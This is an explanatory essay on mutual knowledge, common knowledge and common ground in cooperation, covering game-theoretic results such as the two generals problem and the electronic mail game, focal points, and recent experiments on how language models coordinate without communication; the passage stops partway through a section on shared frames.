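# Mutual knowledge and shared background assumptions in cooperation between agents

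## What mutual knowledge, common knowledge and common ground are

Agents who act together depend on what they know about one another and on much that they leave unsaid. An agent is anything that chooses its actions based on information and goals, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Game theorists ask what agents must know about each other to choose actions that fit together. Philosophers of language and psychologists ask how listeners fill in what speakers leave out, and lawyers and economists ask the same about contracts. All of them deal with background assumptions, the unstated beliefs about facts, word meanings, customs and purposes that each party uses to interpret words and acts. Two parties who want to cooperate can still fail because these assumptions differ, or because neither can tell what the other knows.

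### A closed café

Ana and Ben meet every Saturday at the same café. On the few Saturdays when it was shut, they ended up at the bakery by the station, and both remember this. This week the café is closed for repairs. Ana walked past on Thursday and saw the builders, and Ben heard about it from a neighbour. Neither knows that the other knows, and they can't call each other.

Ana has to work out where Ben will be. If he has heard nothing, he will be at the café door, and she should go there to catch him. If he has heard, he may be at the bakery, unless he is worried that she hasn't heard and has gone to the café to catch her. Ana knows all she needs to know about the café, but she and Ben still have to guess where the other will go.

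A fact is *mutual knowledge* in a group if every member knows it. Let p stand for "the café is closed", and write K(Ana, p) for "Ana knows p". Here K(Ana, p) and K(Ben, p) are both true, so p is mutual knowledge between Ana and Ben. This holds even if neither knows that the other knows p.

Suppose the neighbour also tells Ana that she has told Ben, so that K(Ana, K(Ben, p)) is true as well. Ana still can't be sure what Ben will do. As far as she can tell, he thinks she doesn't know p, so he may go to the café door for her sake. Now suppose instead that each of them learns that the other knows p. Ben may still, as far as Ana can tell, think that she thinks he doesn't know p. He would then expect her at the door and go there. Each further level of knowledge removes one doubt but leaves the same kind of doubt at the next level.

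Let E(p) mean "everyone in the group knows p", let E²(p) mean "everyone knows that E(p)", and so on. Then p is *mutual knowledge* if E(p) is true, and *common knowledge* if every statement in the endless series E(p), E²(p), E³(p), and so on is true. Some philosophers use "mutual knowledge" for the endless series instead. The electronic mail game, a thought experiment about confirmations of confirmations, is the usual way to examine whether people need the whole series in order to act.

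### What a public announcement adds

Suppose that on Friday the café's owner runs into Ana and Ben together and says that the café is closed tomorrow. Neither learns anything new about the café. But each sees the other hear it, and sees the other seeing this, and now both can go to the bakery without a second thought. (They also need their shared memory of the bakery. Common knowledge that one place is shut does not pick another.)

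In that case the announcement only removes doubts. More strangely, people can sometimes deduce a new fact from an announcement of something they all knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives an example set at a barbecue, a variation on a puzzle that J. E. Littlewood published in 1953. Some of the diners have sauce on their faces, and nobody can see their own. The cook announces that at least one face is messy and says that he will ring a bell repeatedly until everyone with a messy face has wiped it.

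Suppose Cathy and Mark are messy and Jennifer is clean. Before the cook's announcement, all three already know that at least one face is messy, because each can see one. But Cathy cannot be sure that *Mark* knows it, because if her own face is clean, he sees only clean faces. After the announcement, she can reason that if she were clean, Mark would have realised at the first ring that he was the messy one and wiped his face. He did not, so she must be messy too. Mark reasons in the same way about her, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. By induction, any number k of messy diners will all wipe their faces at the k-th ring. If the cook had rung the bell without making the announcement, the induction would have no first step, and neither Cathy nor Mark could have worked out that they were messy, however many times the bell rang.

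People are not perfect reasoners, but they do treat public information differently. *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014) tested this with a choice that worked only if a partner made the matching choice. In one version, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, participants played a baker deciding whether to make hot dog buns. This made sense only if the butcher made hot dogs that day, which depended on the price. When a messenger told the price to the baker alone, about 10% took the risk of making buns. In two other groups, the baker knew that the messenger had also told the butcher, and one of these groups had one more level of knowledge about who knew what. Just under half of the bakers in these groups took the risk, according to the same article. More did so when a loudspeaker broadcast the price to everyone.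 The comparison between these two groups and the loudspeaker group is the most informative, because all their bakers knew that the butcher knew the price and the groups differed only in the levels of knowledge above that.

### Coordination games, and two ways to fail

Ana and Ben are playing a *coordination game*, a situation in which each party does best by matching the other's action. Suppose meeting is worth 1 to each, wherever it happens, and missing each other is worth 0. The first number in each cell is Ana's payoff and the second is Ben's.

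| | Ben goes to the café door | Ben goes to the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana goes to the café door** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana goes to the bakery** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, use the same numbers to show that the payoffs in such games do not favour one of the two good outcomes over the other. Each outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing course alone. The players have to rely on their expectations about each other to choose between them.

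In 1740, David Hume described two farmers whose corn will ripen at different times and who each need the other's help to bring in the whole harvest. In the encyclopedia's version, the farmers are Fiona and Alan, and Alan's corn ripens first. If Fiona helps him, he will have nothing more to gain from her when her corn ripens, so he will spare himself the labour of a second harvest. That would give him his best payoff, 4, and her the worst, 0. Fiona can see this, so she does not help, and both lose corn that they could have saved.

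The farmers understand each other perfectly. Fiona declines because she knows what Alan wants and how he reasons, and further levels of knowledge would only make her surer. An enforceable contract would help, as would future dealings that Alan does not want to lose, because either would change the payoffs. A fine for failing to turn up would not help Ana and Ben, since each already wants to be wherever the other is. So cooperation can fail through conflicting interests or through differing understandings, and the remedies have little in common. Most real agreements carry some risk of both. It can be hard to tell afterwards which one caused a failure, since in either case somebody did not do what somebody else was counting on.

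### Lewis, Schiffer and Aumann

The philosopher David Lewis came to coordination games from a question about language. Words like "dog" seem to have their meanings by convention, but nobody ever met to agree on them, and Bertrand Russell and W. V. Quine had pointed out that the first such meeting would have needed a language already. In *Convention*, Lewis (1969) answered that a convention needs no agreement. It is a regular way of acting that people follow in a recurring coordination problem because they expect others to follow it, where some other regularity would have served as well. In the ideal case, all of this is common knowledge among them. Driving on the right is the standard example. Lewis also recalled that when a telephone call dropped in the Oberlin of his youth, the caller rang back and the other person waited. A convention can start by luck, when people do whatever occurs to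 them, some happen to match, and their success becomes a precedent.

Signals fit the same pattern. In the story of Paul Revere's ride, one lantern in the church tower meant the British were coming by land, and two meant by sea. The reverse code would have worked just as well, as long as the sexton and Revere both used it.

Lewis also had to say how ordinary people could come by an endless series of levels. His answer, which Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, reconstructs in detail, starts from some public state of affairs A, such as the owner's remark to Ana and Ben. A is a basis for common knowledge of p when three conditions hold:

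1. Each of them has reason to believe that A obtains.
2. A gives each of them reason to believe that the other has reason to believe this too.
3. A gives each of them reason to believe p.

A gives Ana reason to believe p, and also reason to believe that Ben has reason to believe A. If she may assume that Ben draws the same conclusions from A as she does, she has reason to believe that he has reason to believe p. Repeating this step gives the next level, and so on indefinitely. Nobody has to think infinitely many thoughts, because people can have these reasons without forming the beliefs. Lewis later called the name "common knowledge" unfortunate, since what people hold in this way need not be true.

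Lewis wrote that this derivation works only if the parties have reason to think they share inductive standards and background information. Vromen observes that Lewis never proved this step and that it has to be assumed as an axiom. Suppose the owner had said "we're closed for the holiday", and Ana took the holiday to be Monday while Ben took it to be the whole weekend. They would have heard the same words together but would have no common knowledge about Saturday. Common knowledge therefore depends on shared background assumptions, at least on Lewis's account.

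Stephen Schiffer independently developed a similar notion in *Meaning* (1972), a book about what it is for a speaker to mean something. In his example, two people dine with a candle on the table between them, each facing the candle and the other person.

Game theorists took up the version of common knowledge that the mathematician Robert Aumann defined in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). He used it to prove that two people who start from the same prior probabilities and receive different information cannot end up with different probabilities for the same event if those probabilities are common knowledge. His definition sorts the possible states of the world into cells for each person, where a cell holds the states that the person cannot tell apart. A person knows an event if it holds throughout the cell that contains the true state. Starting from the true state, one can move to any state in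 Ana's cell, from there to any state in Ben's cell around that new state, then to any state in Ana's cell around that one, and so on. The event is common knowledge between Ana and Ben if it holds in every state that such a chain can reach.

Aumann's own example shows why mutual knowledge is too weak for the theorem. There are four equally likely states, a, b, c and d. Person 1 can tell only whether the state is in {a, b} or {c, d}. Person 2 can tell only whether it is d. The event is "a or d", and the true state is a. Person 1 gives the event probability 1/2, Person 2 gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's number. They can go on disagreeing because Person 2 does not know whether Person 1 knows Person 2's number. Person 2 cannot rule out state c, and in state c Person 1 would not know whether that number was 1/3 or 1.

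The theorem also requires a common prior. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly about probabilities, which might count against that assumption, but he added that each may suspect the other of biased reasoning.

Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, argue that game theory lost something valuable by building on later formulations such as Aumann's instead of Lewis's. One loss is Lewis's explicit condition that two people interpret the same evidence the same way, which may not hold and is in doubt when they rely on background assumptions. Aumann's model instead assumes that each person knows which states of the world the other's information can distinguish. He held that this loses no generality, since a full description of a state includes how each person learns about it.

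### Common ground

*Common ground* is what the participants in a conversation take for granted and assume the others take for granted too. The term goes back to Paul Grice's 1967 lectures, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker developed a theory of it to explain presupposition. Someone who says "I have to pick up my sister at the airport" treats it as settled that she has a sister, rather than asserting it. Stalnaker (2002) argued in *Common Ground* that presupposition is more about what speakers assume their listeners already accept than about the truth conditions of sentences.

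In the simplest version, common ground is common belief, the same endless series as before with "believes" in place of "knows". Belief suits conversation better than knowledge because people can take a falsehood for granted together. But even belief is sometimes too strong a requirement. *Logics of Common Ground* (Miller, Pfau and colleagues, 2017), which gives formal definitions for teams of humans and artificial agents, describes a search team whose members all accept a location for the target so that they can proceed, though some of them doubt it.

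Stalnaker uses a power cut to show how common ground grows. When the lights go out in a room where two Californians are sitting, it immediately becomes common belief between them that the lights have gone out. If it was already common belief that the clocks stop when the power fails, it also becomes common belief that the clocks have stopped.

In *Reference Diaries*, the psychologist Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall asked what knowledge a speaker and a listener must share before one of them can say "she" or "the woman" and expect the other to know who it is. In *Common ground*, a chapter of *Using Language*, Clark (1996) widened this into an account of joint action in general, from chess games to business deals. The account includes what Clark called grounding, the talk by which people check that they have understood each other. Common ground can come from experiences that particular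 people have had together or from membership of a community. Two ophthalmologists who have just met, for example, can each assume that the other knows the anatomy of the eye because they belong to the same profession.

Clark thought the endless series could not realistically describe anyone's mind. In his entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he calculates that four levels come to 30 separate propositions for two people and more than 11,000 for nine tourists and a guide. He proposed that people instead keep track of Lewis's public basis, which is the scene, event or agreement they witnessed together.

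Recent experiments mostly support him. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, gave participants stories in which two characters learned of an event, such as a car crash. When the characters had watched it together, participants were on average 87.7% certain that the characters believed it had happened, and 72.5% certain of beliefs about beliefs six levels deep. They were far less certain about the deeper levels when one character had learned of the event without the other knowing. When asked indirectly whether beliefs of any depth at all would be justified, participants agreed 63.3% of the time for the public event and 23.3% of the time in the one-sided case, where the right answer was no. People seem to recognise quite well when an event is public, but they sometimes treat one as public when it isn't.

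That last error matters because nobody can consult common ground directly. Each party acts on its own belief about what the common ground is, and these beliefs can differ without anyone noticing. Clark imagines examining a shell on the beach with his son. He believes they both think it is a snail shell, while his son believes they both think it is a conch. They discover the mistake only later, when Clark mentions the snail shell and his son asks which snail shell he means.

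## How much shared knowledge a joint action needs

Suppose Ana and Ben could text each other about the closed café, but any message might fail to arrive. Computer scientists who studied machines on unreliable networks proved that no number of replies gives two parties common knowledge of what the messages tell them, even though one message and one reply seem enough to get Ana and Ben to the bakery. Whether two parties should act without common knowledge depends on what each stands to gain and lose.

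### Two generals and a messenger

Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. The generals have made no plan and can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour for each trip and may get lost or be captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. E. A. Akkoyunlu, K. Ekanadham and R. V. Huber first published the problem in 1975, as a story about gangsters, and the computer scientist Jim Gray named it the Two Generals Paradox in 1978. In the version Halpern and Moses discuss in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), the messenger happens to get through every time.

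Two generals whose messages might be lost will never attack if each must first be sure that the other will join him. General A sends word to attack at dawn, and B receives it. A won't attack until he knows that B has received it, so B sends back a confirmation. When it arrives, A knows that B knows the plan, but B can't tell whether it arrived, and he knows that A won't attack without it. Another message from A would settle B's doubt but leave A unsure whether that message arrived. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, but whoever sent the latest message is always unsure whether it got through.

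To prove this, suppose some plan guaranteed a joint attack after a certain number of deliveries, and let k be the smallest such number. The sender of the k-th message has to attack without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that the generals attack together, the other general must attack even if the k-th message is lost. So k − 1 deliveries would have been enough, which contradicts the choice of k. Nor can k be zero, because then B would never have heard of the attack.

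Halpern and Moses explained the failure in terms of common knowledge. They showed that under any plan that guarantees a joint attack, it is common knowledge at the moment of attack that both generals are attacking. They also showed that when messages can fail to arrive, communication cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so if no messages had arrived. (If everyone can see a clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, with or without messages.) Generals who receive no messages do not attack, so the only plans that rule out a lone attack are those under which nobody ever attacks.

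Even a perfectly reliable messenger would not be enough for common knowledge if his travel time varied. Suppose two computers, R2 and D2, both know that every message arrives either at once or exactly one second later. R2 sends a message that does not mention the time. R2 must wait a second to know that D2 has it. D2 can't tell whether the message took a second or no time, so it must wait a second after receiving it to know that R2 knows. Each further round of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another second, so the endless series is never complete. If the message had included the time of sending, and both computers could read the same clock, its sending would have become common knowledge after one second.

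Timing is always somewhat uncertain, both in real networks and among people. Halpern and Moses accept that, strictly speaking, even a public announcement cannot give people common knowledge of a new fact, because they don't all take it in at exactly the same instant. Yet people and computers reach agreements all the time. Their explanation is that only perfectly simultaneous action needs common knowledge. If everyone only needs to act within a second of each other, a weaker state is enough, in which everyone learns the fact within the same second, and learns within that second that this is so. A broadcast that reaches everyone within a second produces this state.

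Letting the generals attack at different times does not help, since with an unreliable messenger no plan can guarantee that the second general will ever attack if the first one does. But if they accept a small risk, a plan can make it very likely that neither attacks alone.

### The electronic mail game

Most people would accept a small risk. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) asked what happens when the parties weigh gains against losses instead of requiring certainty.

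Let Ana and Ben each choose between a usual plan and a new plan. On ordinary days, which make up more than half of all days, each gets 1 if both follow the usual plan and 0 if both follow the new one. On special days it is the other way round. On any day, someone who follows the new plan alone loses 2, while the other gets 0. The payoffs on a special day are these, with Ana's first:

| Special day | Ben keeps to the usual plan | Ben follows the new plan |
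|---|---|---|
| **Ana keeps to the usual plan** | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
| **Ana follows the new plan** | −2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only Ana learns what kind of day it is. On a special day, her computer automatically sends a message to Ben's, his confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 0.1 chance of going missing, and the exchange stops when one does, after ten messages on average. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and chooses a plan.

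Suppose Ana's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message was lost, with probability 0.1, or it arrived and Ben's confirmation was lost, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The silence therefore raises the probability that her message was lost from 0.1 to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 0.53. The same calculation applies to either player after any later message that gets no reply, because the silence always has the same two explanations.

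The rest of the argument goes up the counters one step at a time:

1. If Ana's counter shows 0, the day is ordinary. She keeps to the usual plan, since the new one can't earn her more, whatever Ben does.
2. If Ben's counter shows 0, either the day is ordinary or Ana's first message went missing. Even if half of all days were special, the chance of an ordinary day would be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91. Ana would then be keeping to the usual plan, so Ben does too.
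3. If Ana's counter shows 1, she knows that the day is special. But there is a 0.526 chance that Ben's counter shows 0 and that he is keeping to the usual plan. Even if he were certain to follow the new plan in the other case, following it would earn her 0.474 × 1 − 0.526 × 2, or about −0.58 on average. The usual plan earns her 0.
4. If Ben's counter shows 1, there is a 0.526 chance that Ana's still shows 1 and that she is keeping to the usual plan. His sum is the same as hers, and so is his choice.

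This continues without end. After a hundred messages, Ana and Ben both know that the day is special, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for dozens of levels. Yet both keep to the usual plan and get nothing. In the only equilibrium in which Ana follows the usual plan on ordinary days, neither player ever follows the new plan.

A more reliable network would not help. If only one message in a thousand were lost, the average exchange would run to a thousand messages, but a player who got no reply would still put the chance that their own last message was lost at 1/1.999, just over a half. Following the new plan together would be an equilibrium if it were common knowledge that the day was special, but no finite number of levels of mutual knowledge brings the players any closer to that result.

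### How sure is sure enough

Morris and Shin (1996) survey this work in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* and note that common knowledge is necessary for perfect coordination. Less than perfect coordination depends on how likely the other party is to act. Let q be the probability Ana assigns to Ben following the new plan on a special day. If she follows it herself, she earns q × 1 − (1 − q) × 2 on average, which is at least zero when q is at least 2/3.

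In 1989 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet used thresholds of this kind to define *common p-belief*, a weaker form of common knowledge. It replaces "knows" at every level of the endless series with "gives a probability of p or more", so each party must think the event at least that likely, think it at least that likely that the others do too, and so on. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, give the definition in this form and extend the theory to more complicated kinds of information.

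Common p-belief, like common knowledge, involves an endless series of conditions, but there is a way to avoid checking each one. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone gives it a probability of at least p. Oyama (2015) shows in the lecture slides *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* that a fact is common p-belief exactly when some p-evident event has happened that leads everyone to believe the fact with probability at least p. This event plays the same role as the owner's remark in Lewis's example of Ana and Ben, but it leaves room for doubt.

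Suppose Ana and Ben now switch off the automatic confirmations. On a special day, Ana sends one message and follows the new plan, and Ben follows it if the message reaches him. Whenever Ana has sent the message and Ben has received it, Ben is certain of this event and Ana gives it a probability of 0.9. The event is therefore 0.9-evident, which is well above 2/3. Ana can expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 from the new plan, and Ben gets 1 whenever he receives the message. Both do very well even though it is not common knowledge between them that the day is special.

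The new plan fails in the e-mail game, even though the network and the first message are the same, because the players expect confirmations. If Ana expects no reply, her doubt stays at 0.1 when she hears nothing, but if she expects one, silence is evidence that her message was lost. If the players did follow the new plan at some counter readings, the player with the lowest such reading would give a probability of 0.53 to the other being one step behind and keeping to the usual plan. That leaves a probability of at most 0.47 that the other follows the new plan, which is below 2/3. So no set of readings is 2/3-evident, and the special day is never common 2/3-belief, however many messages arrive.

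The size of the loss matters just as much. If the loss from acting alone were 0.5 instead of 2, the threshold would be 1/3, and 0.47 would be enough. The e-mail game's result therefore depends on a loss larger than the gain. When the loss from missing each other is smaller than the gain from meeting, as it is for most people arranging lunch, the chain of doubts need not prevent anyone from acting.

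Limiting the exchange also helps. Suppose Ana and Ben both know that she will send one message, he will confirm it once, and nothing will follow. Ben can follow the new plan when he gets the message, and Ana can when she gets the confirmation. Ben gives the confirmation a 0.9 chance of arriving, so his expected payoff is 0.7, while Ana takes no risk. Compared with a single message, adding the confirmation mostly moves the risk of acting alone from Ana to Ben, and it lowers the chance that both act from 0.9 to 0.81. The parties therefore need to agree in advance which message is the last, as do designers of confirmation procedures for AI agents.

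A third party could instead inform both players in the same way. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* analyses such a mediator and finds that the riskier plan becomes possible if few enough messages go missing. If the mediator sends each player a separate message, with the 0.1 chance of loss used here, a player who receives one is 90% sure that the other has too.

Monderer and Samet's general result gives a condition for a situation to be close enough to common knowledge. It applies to any equilibrium in which each player would strictly lose by changing course, such as both following the new plan on a special day. If the payoffs are very likely to be common p-belief for some p close to 1, then the players have an equilibrium in which they almost always make those choices. By this measure, the single message comes much closer to common knowledge than a hundred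 confirmations do.

### What people do with several levels

The loudspeaker experiment with the butcher and the baker showed that people treat public information as special. An experiment that tested more levels of knowledge showed that people are much worse at telling one level of private knowledge from the next.

Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, had pairs of people play two colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time. Both want to have coffee in the canteen, but only if the other goes too, and anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office. A player who arrives at 8:50 is in time for coffee, but the other may arrive at 9:00. A player who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are in time. One who arrives at 8:30 also knows that the other knows this, and each arrival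 time ten minutes earlier adds another level of knowledge about what the other knows.

The case for the canteen fails step by step, as in the generals' problem. A player who arrives at 9:00 must choose the office. One who arrives at 8:50 knows the other may arrive at 9:00, so the office looks wiser. One who arrives at 8:40 knows the other may arrive at 8:50 and reason the same way, and so on back to 8:10. If a rule sends people to the canteen at some times and not at others, there will be two neighbouring arrival times at which one player goes to the canteen and the other to the office. Since a player must choose the office at 9:00, the only rule that avoids this is always going to the office.

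The players had a financial reason to avoid mismatches. The 680 players recruited online each started with a $10 bonus. After each choice, they stated how certain they were that their partner had made the same choice. A player who was very certain lost a cent or two per round when the choices matched and $9.21 when they did not. Two players who always went to the office and were always very certain would have kept $9.80 each after ten rounds. The average player kept $2.36, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished all ten rounds with any bonus left.

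Players who arrived at 8:40 chose the canteen about 90% of the time, and those who arrived at 8:50 chose it about half the time. These rates hardly changed over the rounds. When both players arrived before 8:50, they met in the canteen more than 80% of the time, but when at least one arrived at 8:50, almost half of the pairs chose different places. A class of 80 students in a course on multi-agent systems, who had already studied social cognition and played without pay, lost about half as much per round. They also went to the canteen if they arrived early enough.

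The players could have reasoned well and still suffered these losses. Going to the office alone lost a player exactly as much as going to the canteen alone, so someone who had worked out the whole argument could safely act on it only if their partner had worked it out too. Nearly everyone who arrived early went to the canteen, so an early arrival did best to go there too. The players could not agree on a rule beforehand.

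The players' answers to questions after the game are better evidence of how they reasoned. Bolander and colleagues asked what arrival time the two players could have agreed on in advance as safe for going to the canteen. About three-quarters of the answers fell between 8:30 and 8:50, and fewer than 4% correctly said that there was no such time. Asked to imagine arriving at 8:10, 89% said it would be common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00, although they may have meant the phrase in its everyday sense. People seem to consider only a level or two of what each knows about the other's knowledge, then treat the matter as settled. That cost these players money, but it may make people readier to cooperate in ordinary life, where the stakes are seldom so lopsided.

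### Whether anyone has common knowledge, or needs it

If people reason only a level or two deep about what others know, common knowledge may not explain anything they do. The philosopher Harvey Lederman argues in his thesis, *Uncommon Knowledge*, that it does not. The main reason for crediting people with common knowledge is that it supposedly best explains their behavior, and he offers a simpler explanation.

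He begins by imagining the generals giving their king the absurd excuse that they had exchanged only seventeen messages and did not feel ready to attack. A general has enough reason to attack if he believes the other will. Suppose an angel visits each general separately and truthfully tells him that the other will attack. Each can then rationally attack, though neither knows what the other believes.

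Lederman is also unconvinced by the theorems that joint attackers must have common knowledge or common belief of the attack. In the usual models, whatever holds in every possible situation is automatically common knowledge. So if the generals in every situation attack only when they believe the other will, the modeller has made that rule common knowledge from the start. Lederman constructs models in which the generals follow the rule, and believe to any chosen finite depth that they do, yet attack together without common belief that they are attacking.

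The induction in the e-mail game has a similar weakness, since it works only if each player expects the other to follow every step. Suppose Ana's counter shows 5, so that Ben has received either four or five messages. If she thinks that 80% of people would follow the new plan after four or more messages, her expected payoff from following it is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Her choice is rational given her belief about other people, and that belief is reasonable. Lederman notes that people do coordinate in laboratory versions of the game, though less often than when they can communicate openly.

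In his last example, two contestants on a game show can see each other's faces and a sapling on the stage. If the sapling is taller than six inches and both press a button, they win $1,000,000. Anyone who presses alone, or when the sapling is too short, pays $10,000. The sapling is nearly six feet tall, so both should press. But eyesight is inexact. Someone who judges the sapling to be 70 inches tall can't rule out that it looks like 69 to the other, and someone who judges it to be 69 can't rule out that it looks like 68 to the first. The same reasoning continues down to six inches, just as it continued up to nine o'clock with the arrival times. So it isn't common knowledge that the sapling is taller than six inches, even though both contestants can plainly see that it is and have no trouble acting on it.

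Defenders of common knowledge can answer some objections, including the common one that nobody can hold infinitely many beliefs. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker replied that tacit beliefs take no effort. Most people believe that no human being weighs more than 2,001 pounds, or 2,002, and so on, without ever having thought about it. Halpern and Moses describe common knowledge as a single state in which everyone knows both the fact and that they are all in that state. Every level of knowing what others know follows from that state, so nobody has to work through the levels one by one. Neither reply helps with the sapling example, where inexact eyesight keeps people from knowing all the levels.

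Common p-belief does help there. With a million dollars to win and ten thousand to lose, a contestant needs only a few per cent confidence that the other will press. Someone who judges the sapling to be exactly three feet tall still thinks it roughly as likely as not that the other's estimate is at least as high. The event that both judge it to be at least three feet is therefore about ½-evident, which is far more than enough. But if the penalty were two million dollars, the threshold would rise above a half, and the inch-by-inch reasoning would again rule out pressing for anyone who followed it to the end. It is hard to believe that two people looking at a six-foot tree would hesitate for that reason. In such cases Lederman's explanation, that people expect each other to do the obvious thing, seems closer to the truth.

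Researchers also disagree about how special the e-mail game is. Lederman points to its lopsided losses and to its automatic messages, which don't reduce the players' payoffs. He cites a 2001 finding by Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson that when people choose whether to send messages, and paying attention to them lowers their payoffs, the stable outcome is to act after a finite number of messages. *Faulty Communication*, however, finds that Rubinstein's result holds with more realistic timing and with more than two players who meet in public but never all together. The result may also hold when players choose whether to communicate.

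The loudspeaker experiment is harder for the sceptics to explain, because people responded to publicity itself and not only to what their partner knew. Lederman would say that people have heard many public announcements and know what others do after them, whereas chains of confirmations are unfamiliar and some people respond to them cautiously. That fits the results, but a theory that takes people's expectations about each other as given can fit almost any result. The view that joint action needs strict common knowledge makes a definite prediction, that nobody will act in the e-mail game, but people do act.

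Together, the arguments on both sides show that each party needs enough confidence that the other will act, and that doubts about the other's beliefs matter when they lower this confidence. A public event is a good way to raise both parties' confidence at once. A message can also do this, as can an option that stands out to both.

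## How shared background lets agents coordinate without talking

Ana and Ben could fall back on the bakery because they had ended up there before. Strangers who cannot talk have no such shared memory, but they still match each other's choices far more often than they would by chance.

### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Meeting there is worth no more than meeting in a library or a bar. But the station was a traditional meeting place, and the students could expect someone with the same problem to think of it too. Schelling's name for such an option is a *focal point*: it stands out to all parties, so each expects the others to choose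 it. (The students lived in New Haven, Connecticut, and their trains to New York arrived at Grand Central. People who came by ferry might have thought of somewhere else.)

Schelling also tried simpler puzzles. In one, two players won a prize if they named the same side of a coin. In one role 16 of 22 people said heads, and in the other 15 of 22 did, so a random pair with one person from each role would match about 58% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. In another puzzle, three players had to put the letters A, B and C in the same order. In the three roles, 9 of 12, 10 of 12 and 14 of 16 people answered ABC, so a random trio with one person from each role would agree on it about 55% of the time, far more often than the 1 time in 36 that trios would agree if they ordered the letters at random.

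*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) reports an experiment in which some people wrote down any answer they liked and others were paid for matching an unseen partner. Asked for a boy's name, 9% of the free choosers wrote John, compared with 50% of those trying to match. The most common colour and number were blue (39%) and 7 (11%) among the free choosers, but red (59%) and 1 (40%) among those trying to match. If the people trying to match had simply written the first thing that came to mind, their answers would have looked like the free choosers'.

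Theorists disagree about how people coordinate without talking. People may guess what a less thoughtful partner would pick, and pick that. Or they may ask which rule would serve both players best if both followed it, which economists call team reasoning. In 2010, Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden told people in Amsterdam and Nottingham either to pick an answer, to guess a partner's pick, or to coordinate with the partner. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) sorted those answers by the kind of option chosen. The Amsterdam participants favoured extreme options when they picked or guessed, but when told to coordinate they switched to another kind and matched more often. This pattern fits team reasoning better than the idea that people guess what a less thoughtful partner would pick.

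Schelling expected people to accept a focal point even when it favoured the other side, since failing to match would be worse for both. The evidence for this is weaker. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) found that even a tiny difference between the two players' payoffs can cause large coordination failures. A payoff difference gives each player another way to tell the options apart, and it may suggest a different choice from the focal point.

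### The same options, described differently

Suppose Ana and Ben each see a row of four squares, three blue and one red, and win a prize if they point to the same one. If both sort the squares by colour, they will choose the red one. If both think of the squares by position, they will probably choose the one on the far left. If Ben is colour-blind, he can only go by position, so the red square that stands out to Ana doesn't help them. The payoffs are the same in every case, but which option stands out depends on how a person thinks of the options, so two people share a focal point only if they think of the options in similar ways.

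Language models show how much this matters, because they often describe a choice differently from people. Aharon and colleagues gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 models. The open models from 2024 and 2025 in their main comparison coordinated about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where people drew more on culture. The models relied more on the order of the list and on which option was in the middle. More reasoning did not help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote a long justification and then chose the first item on the list, though the experimenters had shuffled it. But when the experimenters told models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched each other at least as often as people did. That instruction added no facts about the options and only changed which description the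 models used.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested models on a game in which two descriptions lead to opposite codes. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. Together they gain 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong, or he can decline to guess for 0.5. Alice can signal with a light at no charge, or she can give up 5 to remove the wall, which guarantees them a total of 5. Without an agreed code, Bob has only an even chance of guessing right from a signal, so guessing earns 0 on average and strangers should remove the wall.

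Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean a cat, and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Each called its reading the usual or natural one. When models wrote whole strategies as computer programs, many paired cat with "on" because they put cat before dog and on before off. Others treated off as 0 and on as 1, so "off" meant a cat. Alphabetical order can also differ between languages, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). Translating the game into German, or renaming the signals "red light" and "blue light", changed how often several models removed the wall, even though the payoffs stayed the same.

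### Shared frames

Agents who describe their situation in the same way will at least make compatible choices, though not necessarily good ones. *What Situation Is This?* (Gibbons, LiCalzi and Warglien, 2021) presents a mathematical model of this in workplace culture. In the model, agents unknowingly sort every situation into a few categories. This set of categories is their *frame*, and people in the same organisation share one.

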